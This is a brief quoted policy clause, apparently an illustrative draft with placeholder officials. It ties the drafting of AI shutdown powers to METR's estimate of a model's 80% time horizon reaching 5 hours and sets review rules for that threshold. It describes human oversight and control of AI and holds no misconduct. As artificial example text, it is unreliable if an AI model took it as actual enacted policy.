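> Drafting of shutdown powers will start when METR's central estimate of any model's 80% time horizon reaches 5 hours. If METR changes its tasks, [named official] will decide within 30 days whether to keep this threshold. [Named official] will also review the threshold whenever the estimated doubling time changes by more than a month.
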